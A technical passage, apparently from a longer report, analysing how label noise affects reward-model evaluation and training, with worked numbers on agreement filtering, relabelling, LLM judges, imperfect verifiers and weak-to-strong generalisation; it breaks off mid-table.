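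### Testing with noisy labels

Let *a* now stand for the true pairwise accuracy of the reward model under test, and suppose that a share e of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's own errors. The model gets credit when it and the label are both right or both wrong, so its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

When 25% of test labels are wrong, a rise in true accuracy from 80% to 90% appears as a rise from 65% to 70%, and a perfect model would score 75%. On a test of 1,000 pairs, each score has a 95% margin of error of nearly three points. Even a ten-point improvement is therefore only moderately clear, and most rounds of cleaning improve accuracy by much less.

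Noise of this size occurs in practice. On summaries of news articles, two of Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed 66.9% of the time, which implies that each was wrong about 21% of the time if their errors were independent. Their two reward models matched the labels on 62.4% and 66.5% of the pairs. Under the same assumption, the models' true accuracies were about 71% and 78%, so the measured gap was 4.1 points when the true gap was about 7.

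A team that knew the noise rate e could correct for the shrinkage, but estimates of e vary widely. A measured accuracy of 70% means a true accuracy of 79% if e is 15%, and 90% if e is 25%.

Testing the old and new models on the same pairs helps, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree on 120 of 1,000 pairs and the new model is right on 70 of these, a true gain of two points. If 25% of the labels are wrong, the new model will on average be marked right on 65 of the 120 pairs and the old one on 55. Chance can easily produce a lead of 20 pairs in either direction, so a lead of ten is not good evidence that the new model is better. The team would need about 4,600 test pairs to distinguish a gain of this size from chance, compared with about 1,150 if the labels were correct. This fourfold increase is again 1/(1 − 2e)², with e = 0.25, so noise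 multiplies the number of pairs needed for testing and for training by the same factor.

Asking several language models to vote on the test labels may not remove much noise. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes, and it did not do meaningfully better than its best member.

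A team can instead use another model to judge answers from the language model it trained with the reward model. The judge adds a further distortion because it may be better at recognising good answers than bad ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the direction of this bias. A judge that accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones will overstate the share of good answers when the true share is below 75% and understate it when the true share is above 75%. With this judge, a true rise from 60% to 90% would look like a rise from 66% to 84%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found cases in which a judge compared two models accurately only because it misjudged both by nearly the same amount.

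### How many checked labels a judge can replace

Using the old reward model to judge new ones can rank better models lower. Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 pairs, and two new models keep all 80 correct choices and fix 5 and 10 of the mistakes. The first new model agrees with the old one on 95 pairs and the second on 90, so the better model gets the lower score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens when the better models correct some of the judge's mistakes and add none of their own. They also had Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the MMLU knowledge test, grade ten leading models on that test, and the resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one.

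A team can correct for the judge's bias by having it grade many pairs, measuring on a checked set how far its grades are off on average, and subtracting that error from the estimate of the new model's accuracy. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, even unlimited grades from it improve the estimate no more than doubling the number of checked labels would. With 1,000 checked pairs and such a judge, the team can estimate the new model's accuracy no more precisely than it could with 2,000 checked pairs and no judge.

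How much a judge reduces the number of checked labels needed depends on the correlation ρ between its grades and the true ones. Adding the judge's grades is equivalent to multiplying the number of checked labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² cannot exceed one half under their conditions, so the judge can at most double the effective number of checked labels.

Suppose the old reward model judges the new one, and each is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs. The judge is most useful if the two never make the same mistake. They then disagree on 400 pairs, and the new model is wrong on exactly half of them, so a disagreement does not show which model is wrong. The squared correlation ρ² between the models' agreement and the new model's correctness is 0.375, so each checked label used with the judge is worth at most 1.6 labels used without it. This factor approaches two only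 when both models are almost perfect.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Each grade is simply right or wrong.
- The checked pairs are a random sample of the test pairs.
- The method of estimation is unbiased, meaning that it gives the true accuracy on average.
- The judge's grades are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test is right. For preference pairs, the share of correct grades equals the judge's own pairwise accuracy.

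The limit of two still holds for the standard correction method if the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts, under a similar condition on accuracy. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model under test could save more, up to a factor of four. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible where judging an answer is much easier than producing one. That helps when the model under test writes answers, but a reward model's task is already to judge them.

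In the experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, the savings from judges that gave plain verdicts stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, the savings with GPT-4 as the judge came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it.

The theorem limits only measurement, so a weak reward model might still remove enough wrong labels to improve its successor. To find out whether it did, the team would need almost as many checked pairs as before.

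## How much noise a filter of known accuracy removes

A filter can be wrong more often than the labels it checks and still reduce the share of wrong labels. The calculation below, which doesn't come from any published study, shows how. It assumes that the filter errs equally often on every kind of pair, including mislabeled ones. Cleaning works better under this assumption than it would if the filter tended to repeat the labels' mistakes.

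Suppose 250 of 1,000 preference pairs have wrong labels (e = 0.25), and a filter prefers the better answer 70% of the time (a = 0.7). The filter is less accurate than the labels, which are right 75% of the time. Because its errors are independent of the label errors, it is right on 70% of both the 750 correctly labelled pairs and the 250 wrongly labelled ones.

| Label | Filter | Share of all pairs | Pairs in the example |
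|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | a(1 − e) | 525 |
| wrong | right | ae | 175 |
| right | wrong | (1 − a)(1 − e) | 225 |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − a)e | 75 |

### Keeping the agreements

Agreement filtering keeps the 525 pairs on which label and filter are both right and the 75 on which both are wrong. The share of pairs kept is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a + e − 2ae,

and the share of kept pairs with a correct label is

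a(1 − e) / (a + e − 2ae).

In the example, 525 of the 600 kept labels (87.5%) are correct, so a filter with a 30% error rate has cut the noise rate from 25% to 12.5%.

Agreement between two independent judges is evidence that both are right. Before filtering, right labels outnumber wrong ones by three to one. The filter keeps 70% of the right labels but only 30% of the wrong ones, which multiplies that ratio by 7/3 and makes it seven to one. Any reward model that is right more than half the time will raise the share of correct labels. A weak model therefore seems able to clean data for a stronger one, but the improvement can be small. A filter that is right 55% of the time would raise correctness only from 75% to 78.6%.

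*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) applies the same operation to ordinary classification and calls the remaining examples the consensus set. The motivation is also the same, that the examples where filter and label agree may be fewer but much more accurate. However, this filter was trained on the labels it checks, so its errors may not be independent of the errors in those labels.

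To catch random flips, a filter has to compare its own prediction with the label. When Gao and colleagues kept only confident labels, it did not help against uniform flips, because a random flip is as likely on a high-confidence pair as on any other. Agreement filtering can catch these flips because an independent filter disagrees with a wrong label more often than with a right one.

### Replacing the labels

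Relabelling discards the original labels, so the new ones are right exactly as often as the filter is. In the example, correctness falls from 75% to 70%. The filter repairs 175 wrong labels but spoils 225 right ones, a net loss of 50. In general, the change in the share of correct labels is

ae − (1 − a)(1 − e) = a − (1 − e).

This is positive only if *a* exceeds 1 − e, so the filter must be right more often than the labels are. Flipping every label the filter disagrees with produces the same labels as relabelling, so the same condition applies. In the example, only 175 of the 400 disagreements are label errors. The original label is right in the other 56%, so a disagreement is enough reason to doubt a label but not to reverse it.

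Flipping labels can help in practice. In *RLTHF* (2025), language models improved more after a model reversed the 20% to 25% of labels it disagreed with.

A developer who knows only how often the filter and the labels disagree can't tell whether flipping would help. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. If k is the share of pairs on which the two agree, the formula for the share kept can be rearranged to give

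e = (a − k) / (2a − 1).

A five-point difference in the reward model's assumed accuracy can determine whether flipping the labels it disagrees with helps or does harm. With k = 0.771, an accuracy of 85% implies a noise rate of 11%. Label errors would then account for 42% of the disagreements, so flipping those labels would do harm. An accuracy of 90% implies a noise rate of 16%. Label errors would then account for 63% of the disagreements, so flipping would help.

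### Counting the lost pairs

In the example, agreement filtering removes 175 wrong labels and 225 right ones. We can check whether this helps overall by using the earlier rule that n pairs with uniform noise e are worth n(1 − 2e)² clean ones. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys the theory behind such rules. If the filter's errors are independent of everything else, the remaining noise is also uniform, so the rule still applies.

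The original 1,000 pairs are worth 1,000 × 0.5² = 250 clean ones. The 600 pairs the filter keeps have 12.5% noise and are worth 600 × 0.75², or about 338 clean pairs. Relabelling keeps all 1,000 pairs but leaves them with 30% noise, so they are worth 160.

The general comparison uses the noise rate after filtering. Among the kept pairs, the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones is (a − e)/(a + e − 2ae). Squaring this and multiplying by the share of pairs kept gives the usable information per original pair:

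(a − e)² / (a + e − 2ae), compared with (1 − 2e)² before filtering.

In the example it rises from 0.25 to 0.34. The 400 discarded pairs would have contributed very little, because their labels are right only 56% of the time and by the same rule they are worth about six clean pairs.

A less accurate filter can raise the share of correct labels and still make the data less useful. If *a* is 0.6, agreement filtering keeps 550 pairs and raises correctness to 82%, but those pairs are worth only 223 clean ones, while the unfiltered data is worth 250. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, the filter must be more than 62.5% accurate to make the data more useful.

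| Noise rate e | Accuracy needed for agreement filtering to add information | Accuracy needed for relabelling to add information |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.3% | 95% |
| 10% | 78.1% | 90% |
| 20% | 66.4% | 80% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 30% | 59.3% | 70% |
| 40% | 54.3% | 60% |

Cleaner data requires a more accurate filter. The older reward models in the survey by Gao and colleagues, which were right on 63% to 79% of pairs, would all add information at 25% noise, but only the very best would at 10%. At 25% noise, relabelling retains more information than agreement filtering once the filter's accuracy *a* passes about 88%, because discarding a pair then throws away a filter judgment that is usually right.

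Even a worthwhile filter may bring only a modest gain. Going from 250 to 338 clean pairs is less than half a doubling. Stiennon and colleagues found a gain of 1.1 points per doubling, and at that rate the extra pairs would add about half a point of accuracy, too little to detect on most test sets.

Experiments on this trade-off have similarly mixed results. Gao and colleagues filtered out pairs without replacing them. When the noise was not purely random, removing more than half the pairs could still improve training, but stricter filtering hurt it. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) compares subsets of equal size so that the number of examples cannot affect the result. Selection by a reward model clearly beat random selection on some data sets and made less difference on others.

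Theory also suggests that discarding data is often a mistake. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) simulated a filter that kept only the examples it judged hard. Training on everything gave the lowest error when data were scarce or the labels poor, and keeping a small selection did better only when data were plentiful and the labels correct. The filter chose examples by difficulty without checking their labels, so the result doesn't contradict the break-even table, but it is a reminder that an example's value depends on more than whether its label is correct.

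### A good model can be a poor filter

The calculation treats *a* as a known number, which a developer might take from a public benchmark. But research on image captions suggests that the model with the best benchmark score may not be the best at cleaning data.

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) used various CLIP models, which score how well a caption matches an image, to select the best-matching pairs from a pool of 128 million collected from the web. They trained a new model on each selection and measured its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. A filter's own ImageNet accuracy did not predict the accuracy of the model trained on its selection. One filter scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's CLIP models on ImageNet but was as good at selecting data.

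The quality of the filter's own training data mattered much more. Fang and colleagues started with 10 million carefully collected image-caption pairs and gradually replaced them with unfiltered ones. The filter's ImageNet accuracy declined steadily, but its selections were only slightly better than no filtering once even a small portion of the training pairs was unfiltered. A team that filters data with a reward model trained on noisy labels may face the same problem, and may not be able to detect it from the model's benchmark score.

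Verified data were also more useful for training the filter than for training the final model. Fang and colleagues had 357 million image-caption pairs that people had verified. The final model reached 72.9% on ImageNet when they used these pairs to train the filter, and 70.6% when they used a weaker filter and added the pairs to the final training data instead. This is encouraging for a team with a checked set of preference pairs, but few such sets are nearly that large.

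Later work has kept the basic approach and improved the filter. The model trained on Fang and colleagues' best selection from the 128 million pairs scored 37.1% on ImageNet, and *Filter Like You Test* (2025) raised this to 40.1%. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) still treats their filter as the strongest baseline. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that filtering with a pre-trained model helps, assuming the pairs become corrupted in a particular way.

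The claim that filtering skill and task skill are unrelated has held up less well. In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) found that the two rise together during a single training run. They also cite a 2024 study that reported a striking correlation across five models trained on similar data. Fang and colleagues may have found no correlation because they compared models trained on different data. Even so, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that their small filter selected data about as well as a larger and more accurate model from OpenAI.

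They also compared filtering with training on all the data. They trained a model, used it to select the best 30% of the data, trained a new model from scratch on the selection, and repeated this. Average performance on 38 tasks rose from 13.5% to 15.6% after three rounds of filtering, but one model trained on all the data for as long as the four models combined reached 18.4%. In longer runs, a model trained only on pairs selected by OpenAI's CLIP scored 7.3% on ImageNet, compared with 9.0% for a model trained on all the data. Mixing the selected pairs back into the full data set raised the score to 9.8%. Giving doubtful pairs less weight may therefore work better than deleting them.

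These results don't carry over directly to reward models. An image-recognition test measures a different skill from matching captions to images, whereas a reward model picks the better of two answers both when it is tested as a judge and when it filters data. But the pairs in a benchmark differ from the data a team wants to clean, so the team still has to measure *a* on a checked sample of its own data. This takes far fewer labels than detecting a small improvement in the final model. With 150 checked pairs, an estimate of 70% has a margin of error of about seven points, which is just small enough to rule out the break-even value of 62.5%.

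### Filtering preference pairs with a reward model

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, tested agreement filtering on five public collections of preference data. A reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed with 70% to 80% of the labels in four collections and with more in the fifth, which contains programming answers. They removed the pairs where it disagreed with the label, and used DPO to train two language models on each collection before and after filtering. The average score over 14 benchmarks rose in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. They did not replace the discarded pairs, so these gains already reflect the effect of training on less data.

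The same filter did much less well when used alone to build a new collection. Djuhera and colleagues built a mixture called UltraMix by selecting pairs from all five sources in three steps. A language model rated the quality of each prompt, the reward model checked the label, and a final step added pairs for task types the mixture lacked. They then left out some of these steps and compared the results with TuluDPO, the best of the original collections.

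| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, average score | Qwen-2.5-7B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO, unfiltered | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Mixture, reward filter only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Mixture, prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Mixture, all steps except the reward filter | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| UltraMix, all steps | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The reward filter on its own produced the worst mixture, about two points below TuluDPO for both models, but removing it from the full recipe lowered the score by more than three points. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that the three signals complement one another. Part of the two-point gap may come from the source data rather than the filter, because the mixture draws on four collections that were already weaker than TuluDPO.

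Filtering can also change the mix of prompts in a data set. An early version of UltraMix kept only pairs with good prompts, agreeing labels and fairly high rewards. By the researchers' count, reasoning prompts fell from 19.0% of TuluDPO to 5.8% of the mixture, and requests for information from 48.6% to 28.5%. The researchers then added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, and later 3,000 on reasoning and information seeking, for which they relaxed the prompt standard. These additions raised the Llama model's average from 54.16 to 56.04. The formulas above cannot predict this kind of effect because they assume that the filter discards the same share of every kind of pair.

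They also assume that the filter's errors are independent of the label errors. At the same accuracy, agreement filtering would leave cleaner data if the filter erred less often on wrongly labelled pairs than on the rest, and noisier data if it erred more often on them. Dohmatob and colleagues' theory uses three quantities: how closely the labels follow the truth, how closely the filter follows the truth, and how closely the filter follows the labels. Independence lets us calculate the third from the first two, which otherwise don't determine it. Suppose the filter in the example is still right on 700 of the 1,000 pairs, but its 300 mistakes include all 250 pairs with wrong labels. It would then agree with 950 labels, of which 700, or 73.7%, are correct, so filtering would leave the data slightly noisier than before. A reward model trained on similar labels could well have learned similar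 mistakes, so the independence assumption has to be tested.

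## Why the filter's mistakes pass into the new model

After agreement filtering, every remaining label matches the weak reward model's. A developer could therefore delete the labels, relabel the same pairs with that model, and get the same data set. A new model trained on this data learns the weak model's judgement, and the annotators' judgement affects only which pairs are in the data.

### From random noise to systematic error

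In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, a filter with 70% accuracy keeps 600 and raises the share of correct labels from 75% to 87.5%. But it matters which pairs still have wrong labels, as we can see by separating the pairs the filter judges correctly from those it misjudges.

| | 700 pairs the filter judges correctly | 300 pairs the filter judges wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 525 right labels, 175 wrong | 225 right labels, 75 wrong |
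| After filtering | 525 right labels, 0 wrong | 0 right labels, 75 wrong |

Before filtering, right labels outnumber wrong ones three to one in both groups. Suppose the 300 pairs have something in common, such as a worse answer that sounds more confident, and the filter has learned to prefer confident answers. In a random sample of nine such pairs, most of the original labels would be right about 95% of the time, so a capable model with enough of these pairs could average out the noise. The filter removes all 225 right labels, which could have corrected its mistake, and leaves only labels that favour the worse answer. Collecting and filtering more pairs of this kind would only add more wrong labels.

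A model that fits the kept data will therefore copy the filter on both groups and be right on 70% of new pairs. Trained on enough of the original data, it could have come close to 100%. Filtering has left fewer errors, but they now form a pattern the model can learn.

The new model will also be overconfident. With 25% noise, the margin that best fits the labels is log 3, about 1.10, in favour of the better answer. Once every label agrees with the filter, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the margins grow, so training widens them even where the filter is wrong. Testing on held-out filtered data would not reveal the problem, because the new model would match every label. On unfiltered pairs it would match 60% of the labels, while a perfect model would match 75%.

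Relabelling leads to the same 70% because the filter again supplies every label. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work for a closely related warning that a reward model trained on all of its own pseudo-labels will perform no differently from before.

Copying the filter can still improve the new model. A model that would reach only 65% accuracy on scarce, noisy data gains by copying a filter that is right 70% of the time, while a model that could have reached 85% loses accuracy. This may explain the gains that Djuhera and colleagues measured after agreement filtering.

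The argument also depends on the filter's mistakes following a pattern that the new model can learn. If the mistakes were random, the new model could average them out, and filtering would make the data more useful, as calculated earlier. A reward model's mistakes do depend on the text of the answers, but another model may not learn all of them, which is one way a student model can outperform its teacher.

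### What the discarded pairs could have shown

The original labels affect the filtered data only by determining which pairs remain. The filter keeps 75% of the pairs it judges correctly and only 25% of those it judges wrongly. The Bradley-Terry loss does not account for missing pairs, so the new model cannot learn from this difference, but a developer can. If the filter disagrees with most of the labels on one type of question, either the filter or the labels must be poor on that type.

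Disagreements between the filter and the labels do not by themselves show which is wrong. A filter that is always wrong on questions with 25% label noise disagrees with 75% of the labels, and so does a filter that is always right on questions with 75% label noise. Djuhera and colleagues found a non-negligible share of disagreements in most types of task and took this as support for filtering, but it could equally be a reason to check the filter. *CleanRM*, which deals with ratings of single answers, notes that noisy feedback alone generally cannot reveal how the noise rate varies between examples, so its method requires a few clean labels. For a type of question with many disagreements, checking a few dozen pairs would often be enough to tell a bad filter from bad labels.

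A milder filter can avoid reversing the preference. Among the 300 pairs the filter misjudges, right labels stay in the majority as long as more than 75 of the 225 survive. The developer could therefore delete just under two thirds of the disagreements at random, or keep them all at a little more than one third of the normal weight. At 40% noise, the developer would have to keep more than two thirds of the disagreements.

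Full agreement filtering can also turn a slight bias into a strong one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers a bias that shifts the chance of preferring one answer from 50% to 53%. It argues that reward models are likely to learn such shifts, because the shifts are consistent within a type of prompt and raters who work under the same conditions may share them. In the Bradley-Terry model, 53% corresponds to a margin of only 0.12, but the filter uses only the margin's sign. If the filter gives the favoured style an extra 0.12 on every otherwise even pair, it will keep the 53 labels in 100 that favour the style and discard the other 47. The new model is then trained only on labels that favour the style, although the annotators barely preferred it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* warns that reinforcement learning amplifies a reward model's errors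 further.

Liu and colleagues checked how often people agreed with a filter's decisions on real preference pairs. When the filter was an 8-billion-parameter public reward model, people agreed with it on 69% of the labels it kept and 57% of the labels it flipped. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 72% and 61%. If the people themselves erred on a fifth of the pairs, independently of the labels and the filter, then about 82% of the labels the smaller model kept were right, and the other 18% were wrong even though the filter agreed with them.

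Liu and colleagues used two reward models together to clean their data. They report high human agreement with the results, particularly on flipped pairs, and conclude that their method reduces systematic errors instead of amplifying them. This is evidence against the idea that every filter just imposes its own biases on the data. However, an average over a random sample can hide a type of question on which the filter is usually wrong, so the evidence would be more convincing if they reported agreement for each type separately.

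### When the filter has already seen the labels

If the filter was trained on the labels it checks, its errors are unlikely to be independent of the errors in those labels. Teams with only one data set often train the filter this way.

A large network can memorise individual examples. Suppose an annotator clicked the wrong button on the pair about yellow leaves. The network may learn to score the false answer higher by relying on something peculiar to that pair, such as a rare phrase, without changing its scores for other answers. This does little harm on new pairs. But if the team then uses the same network as a filter, its margin on this pair will be positive and the wrong label will pass.

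If the filter in the example had memorised half of all the labels, right and wrong alike, and judged the rest with 70% accuracy, it would keep 800 pairs, 79.7% of them correctly labelled. Of the pairs kept by a filter that had never seen the labels, 87.5% would be correctly labelled. But the memorising filter would agree with 80% of all the labels and the other filter with only 60%, so a team that took agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the memorising one.

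Yeh and Li compared filters trained on the data they were cleaning with filters that were not. In one method, they trained eight reward models on the target data set, averaged their margins and removed the pairs with the lowest averages. The eight models had different random starting points, but all were trained on the same wrong labels. In the other, they removed a pair if more than half of six public reward models disagreed with its label. Yeh and Li then used DPO to train Llama3-8B on the remaining pairs and scored the resulting model's answers with a separate reward model.

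| Data set | No cleaning | Removal by eight models trained on the same labels | Removal by majority vote of six public models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.33 | 7.29 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.25 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 8.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 6.83 |

The public models did better than the models trained on the same labels on all four data sets, even though Yeh and Li tried four removal rates for the latter and reported the best result. Memorisation may explain part of the difference, but the public models were also among the strongest available, and the reward model that scored the answers may share some of their preferences. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, the models trained on the same labels did slightly better on UltraFeedback.

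Self-training in image classification has a similar problem. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) defines confirmation bias as a network's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels. The network trains on its mistakes as though they were correct, and its confidence in them grows. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) finds that the bias is more severe when labels are scarce, and suggests that most of the overfitting happens early in training, when more of the pseudo-labels are wrong. Agreement filtering is a milder case, because a mistake gets through only if an annotator made it too.

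The 2019 method reduces the bias by including a minimum number of labelled examples in every training batch, so the network regularly trains on correct labels alongside its own predictions. A team with a checked set of preference pairs could do the same. The method also uses probabilities instead of single definite labels as training targets, which makes the network less overconfident.

Another partial remedy is to score each part of the data with a model that has not seen it. The team divides the pairs into five parts, trains a reward model on four of them, uses it to filter the fifth, and repeats this for every part. Pairs that share a prompt or an answer should stay in the same part, or training on one may still affect the model's score for another. Each model trains on 80% of the data, which would lower accuracy by about a third of a percentage point at the rate Stiennon and colleagues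 found. Margins from different models may not be on the same scale, so a team that removes the pairs with the lowest margins should select them separately within each part.

Checking each of five parts of the data with a filter trained on the other four prevents the filter from approving a wrong label just because it has memorised that pair. This does not help with mistakes that recur throughout the data. If 70% of the labels on drug interactions are wrong in every part, a filter trained on any four parts can learn the reversed preference and apply it to the fifth.

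### Filters remove close pairs first

Filters and annotators both make more mistakes when two answers are similar in quality, so agreement filtering discards more of these pairs. Suppose half the pairs are clear and half are close. Annotators mislabel 5% of the clear pairs and 40% of the close ones, while the filter is right on 95% of the clear pairs and 55% of the close ones. Even with independent errors, the filter keeps 90.5% of the clear pairs and only 51% of the close ones, so the share of close pairs in the data falls from 50% to 36%.

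A new model may learn more from close pairs than from clear ones. The Bradley-Terry loss adjusts the two scores in proportion to σ(−margin), which is about 0.05 when the current margin is 3 and 0.45 when it is 0.2. A close pair moves the scores more than nine times as much as a clear pair that the model already ranks correctly. If the close pair's label is wrong, it moves the scores about as much in the wrong direction, so the benefit depends on right labels outnumbering wrong ones.

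Stiennon and colleagues tested whether doubtful labels were worth keeping. Their labellers compared summaries on a nine-point scale that recorded how confident they were. For each labeller, the team set a confidence threshold above which they expected labels to match the researchers' judgement 80% of the time on average. Labels below the threshold improved the reward model less than labels above it, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not help, and filtering the data generally hurt the reward model's accuracy.

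The agreement rates suggest why. Even for the least proficient labellers and the most difficult comparisons, labellers and researchers agreed about 65% of the time. If both erred independently and equally often, about 23% of such labels would be wrong, so the labels would still carry plenty of information. But this result concerns people's confidence, and a reward model's margin may be better or worse at identifying wrong labels. Stiennon and colleagues did not report the size of the effect.

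Yeh and Li's results are more favourable to filtering. Many of the 50 HelpSteer2 pairs they examined from those flagged by the majority vote had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Answers to such prompts tend to be generic or invented, so neither is clearly better and there is little to learn from comparing them. This may be why removing flagged pairs generally worked better than flipping their labels. The best amount to remove varied by dataset. When the models trained on the same labels removed 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of UltraFeedback, the average score fell steadily from 3.99 to 3.73, but on HelpSteer2 removing 10% gave the worst result.

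Strict thresholds cause a similar problem in image classification. *Towards Self-Adaptive Pseudo-Label Filtering for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023) warns that a high, constant confidence threshold excludes most of the pseudo-labelled data, so the network may overfit its few labelled examples early in training.

### Theorems about imperfect verifiers

Researchers have studied mathematically how an imperfect filter affects models trained on machine-generated data. A model trained repeatedly on its own output can get steadily worse, a problem called model collapse. One defence is a verifier, a person or model that rejects bad examples before training.

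Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, consider a simple classifier that learns from another model's labels, a share p of which are wrong. A verifier keeps each right label with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ. They prove that with unlimited data the classifier becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and always wrong if p is above it. At this threshold, the verifier keeps equal numbers of right and wrong labels.

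For agreement filtering with independent errors, φ equals the filter accuracy *a* and ψ equals 1 − *a*, so p* equals *a*. With a filter that is right 70% of the time, the classifier would learn perfectly from data with 25% noise. This seems to contradict the argument that the new model ends up 70% accurate.

The explanation is that the theorem assumes any two examples of the same class are about equally similar, so there is no group on which the classifier could learn a separate rule. It has to follow the overall majority, and the 525 right labels outnumber the 75 wrong ones. But if the new model can tell apart the pairs that the filter judges correctly and wrongly, we can apply the formula to each group. On the 700 pairs the filter judges correctly, it keeps every right label and no wrong ones, so p* is 1 and the model learns the correct preference. On the other 300, it keeps every wrong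 label and no right ones, so p* is 0 and any noise reverses the preference, which again leaves the new model with 70% accuracy.

Feng and colleagues ran a simulation in which the verifier's decision boundary was tilted 15 degrees from the true one. Training a classifier on about 10,000 selected examples gave better results than training on more. This may be because the classifier learns the broad distinction first and needs more data to learn the verifier's tilt.

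Feng and colleagues also tested real language models on news summaries. A fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the Llama-2 model that had generated the data, but its selections from that data were about as useful as random ones. Training on summaries that Llama-2 selected from its own output produced a better model than the original. They attribute this improvement to new information from the larger pool of news articles it could choose from.

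A team can use the theorem to test its preference data before training anything. On a checked set, the team can measure what share of the right labels and what share of the wrong labels its filter keeps, and then calculate p*. It should do this separately for each important type of question.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, criticise the assumption of random label noise and study a verifier with a consistent bias. Their model first estimates the parameters of a linear regression from a small set of real data. In each round, it generates data from its current estimate, the verifier accepts or rejects each point, and the model re-estimates the parameters from the accepted points alone. The verifier has its own parameters, which they call its "knowledge center", and accepts points that are close enough to what those parameters predict.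 The verifier's bias is the distance between its parameters and the true ones.

One round of verification reduces the random error in the original estimate but adds some of the verifier's bias. The estimate improves if the reduction in random error outweighs the added bias. Over many rounds, with a growing number of accepted points, the estimate converges to the verifier's knowledge center, whether or not that center is correct. A stricter verifier makes the estimate converge faster, but to the same value.

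For example, suppose the true value of a parameter is 10, the verifier's value is 9 and the first estimate is 13. If each round closes a fifth of the gap to the verifier's value, the estimate falls to 12.2 after one round and 10.05 after six. The error has then shrunk from 3 to 0.05, but further rounds move the estimate past the true value towards 9, and the error grows back towards 1. A team that tested only the first few rounds would see steady improvement and might decide to continue.

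Yi and colleagues found similar limits in an experiment with handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own output that a verifier rated highest. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's error score fell quickly, then levelled off. Its best score was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed. The improvement depended on how much the verifier had learned from real images outside the generator's training set.

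These theorems do not apply directly to reward models. Linear regression has one true set of parameters, while people can reasonably disagree about which answer is better. Preference cleaning also starts with labels from outside the model. The loop studied by Yi and colleagues discards such labels after the first estimate, but a team that cleans its data in rounds can keep using them by filtering the full original set each time, instead of only the pairs kept in the previous round. This does not help if the new model has learned to copy its filter exactly, because it will then select the same 600 pairs again.

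## When a stronger model outgrows a weaker teacher

A new model ends up exactly as accurate as its filter only if it learns every pattern in the filter's mistakes, and a strong pretrained model may not learn them all. It already knows a lot about leaves, drugs and grief from ordinary text, so it may need preference labels only to learn which distinctions matter. Labels that are right 70% of the time might be enough for that. The model could then correctly judge many of the pairs the filter got wrong.

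In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model (the student) trains on labels from a weak model (the teacher) and becomes more accurate than the teacher. If reward models did this reliably, a weak model could clean data for a stronger one after all.

### OpenAI's experiments

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels alone. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to measure the accuracy it could reach without a weak teacher. For reward modelling, the labels treated as correct were human comparisons from data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

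Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher scores 70%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 2 of the 10 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 20%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 70%, so it would recover 0%.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on the teacher's labels |
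|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
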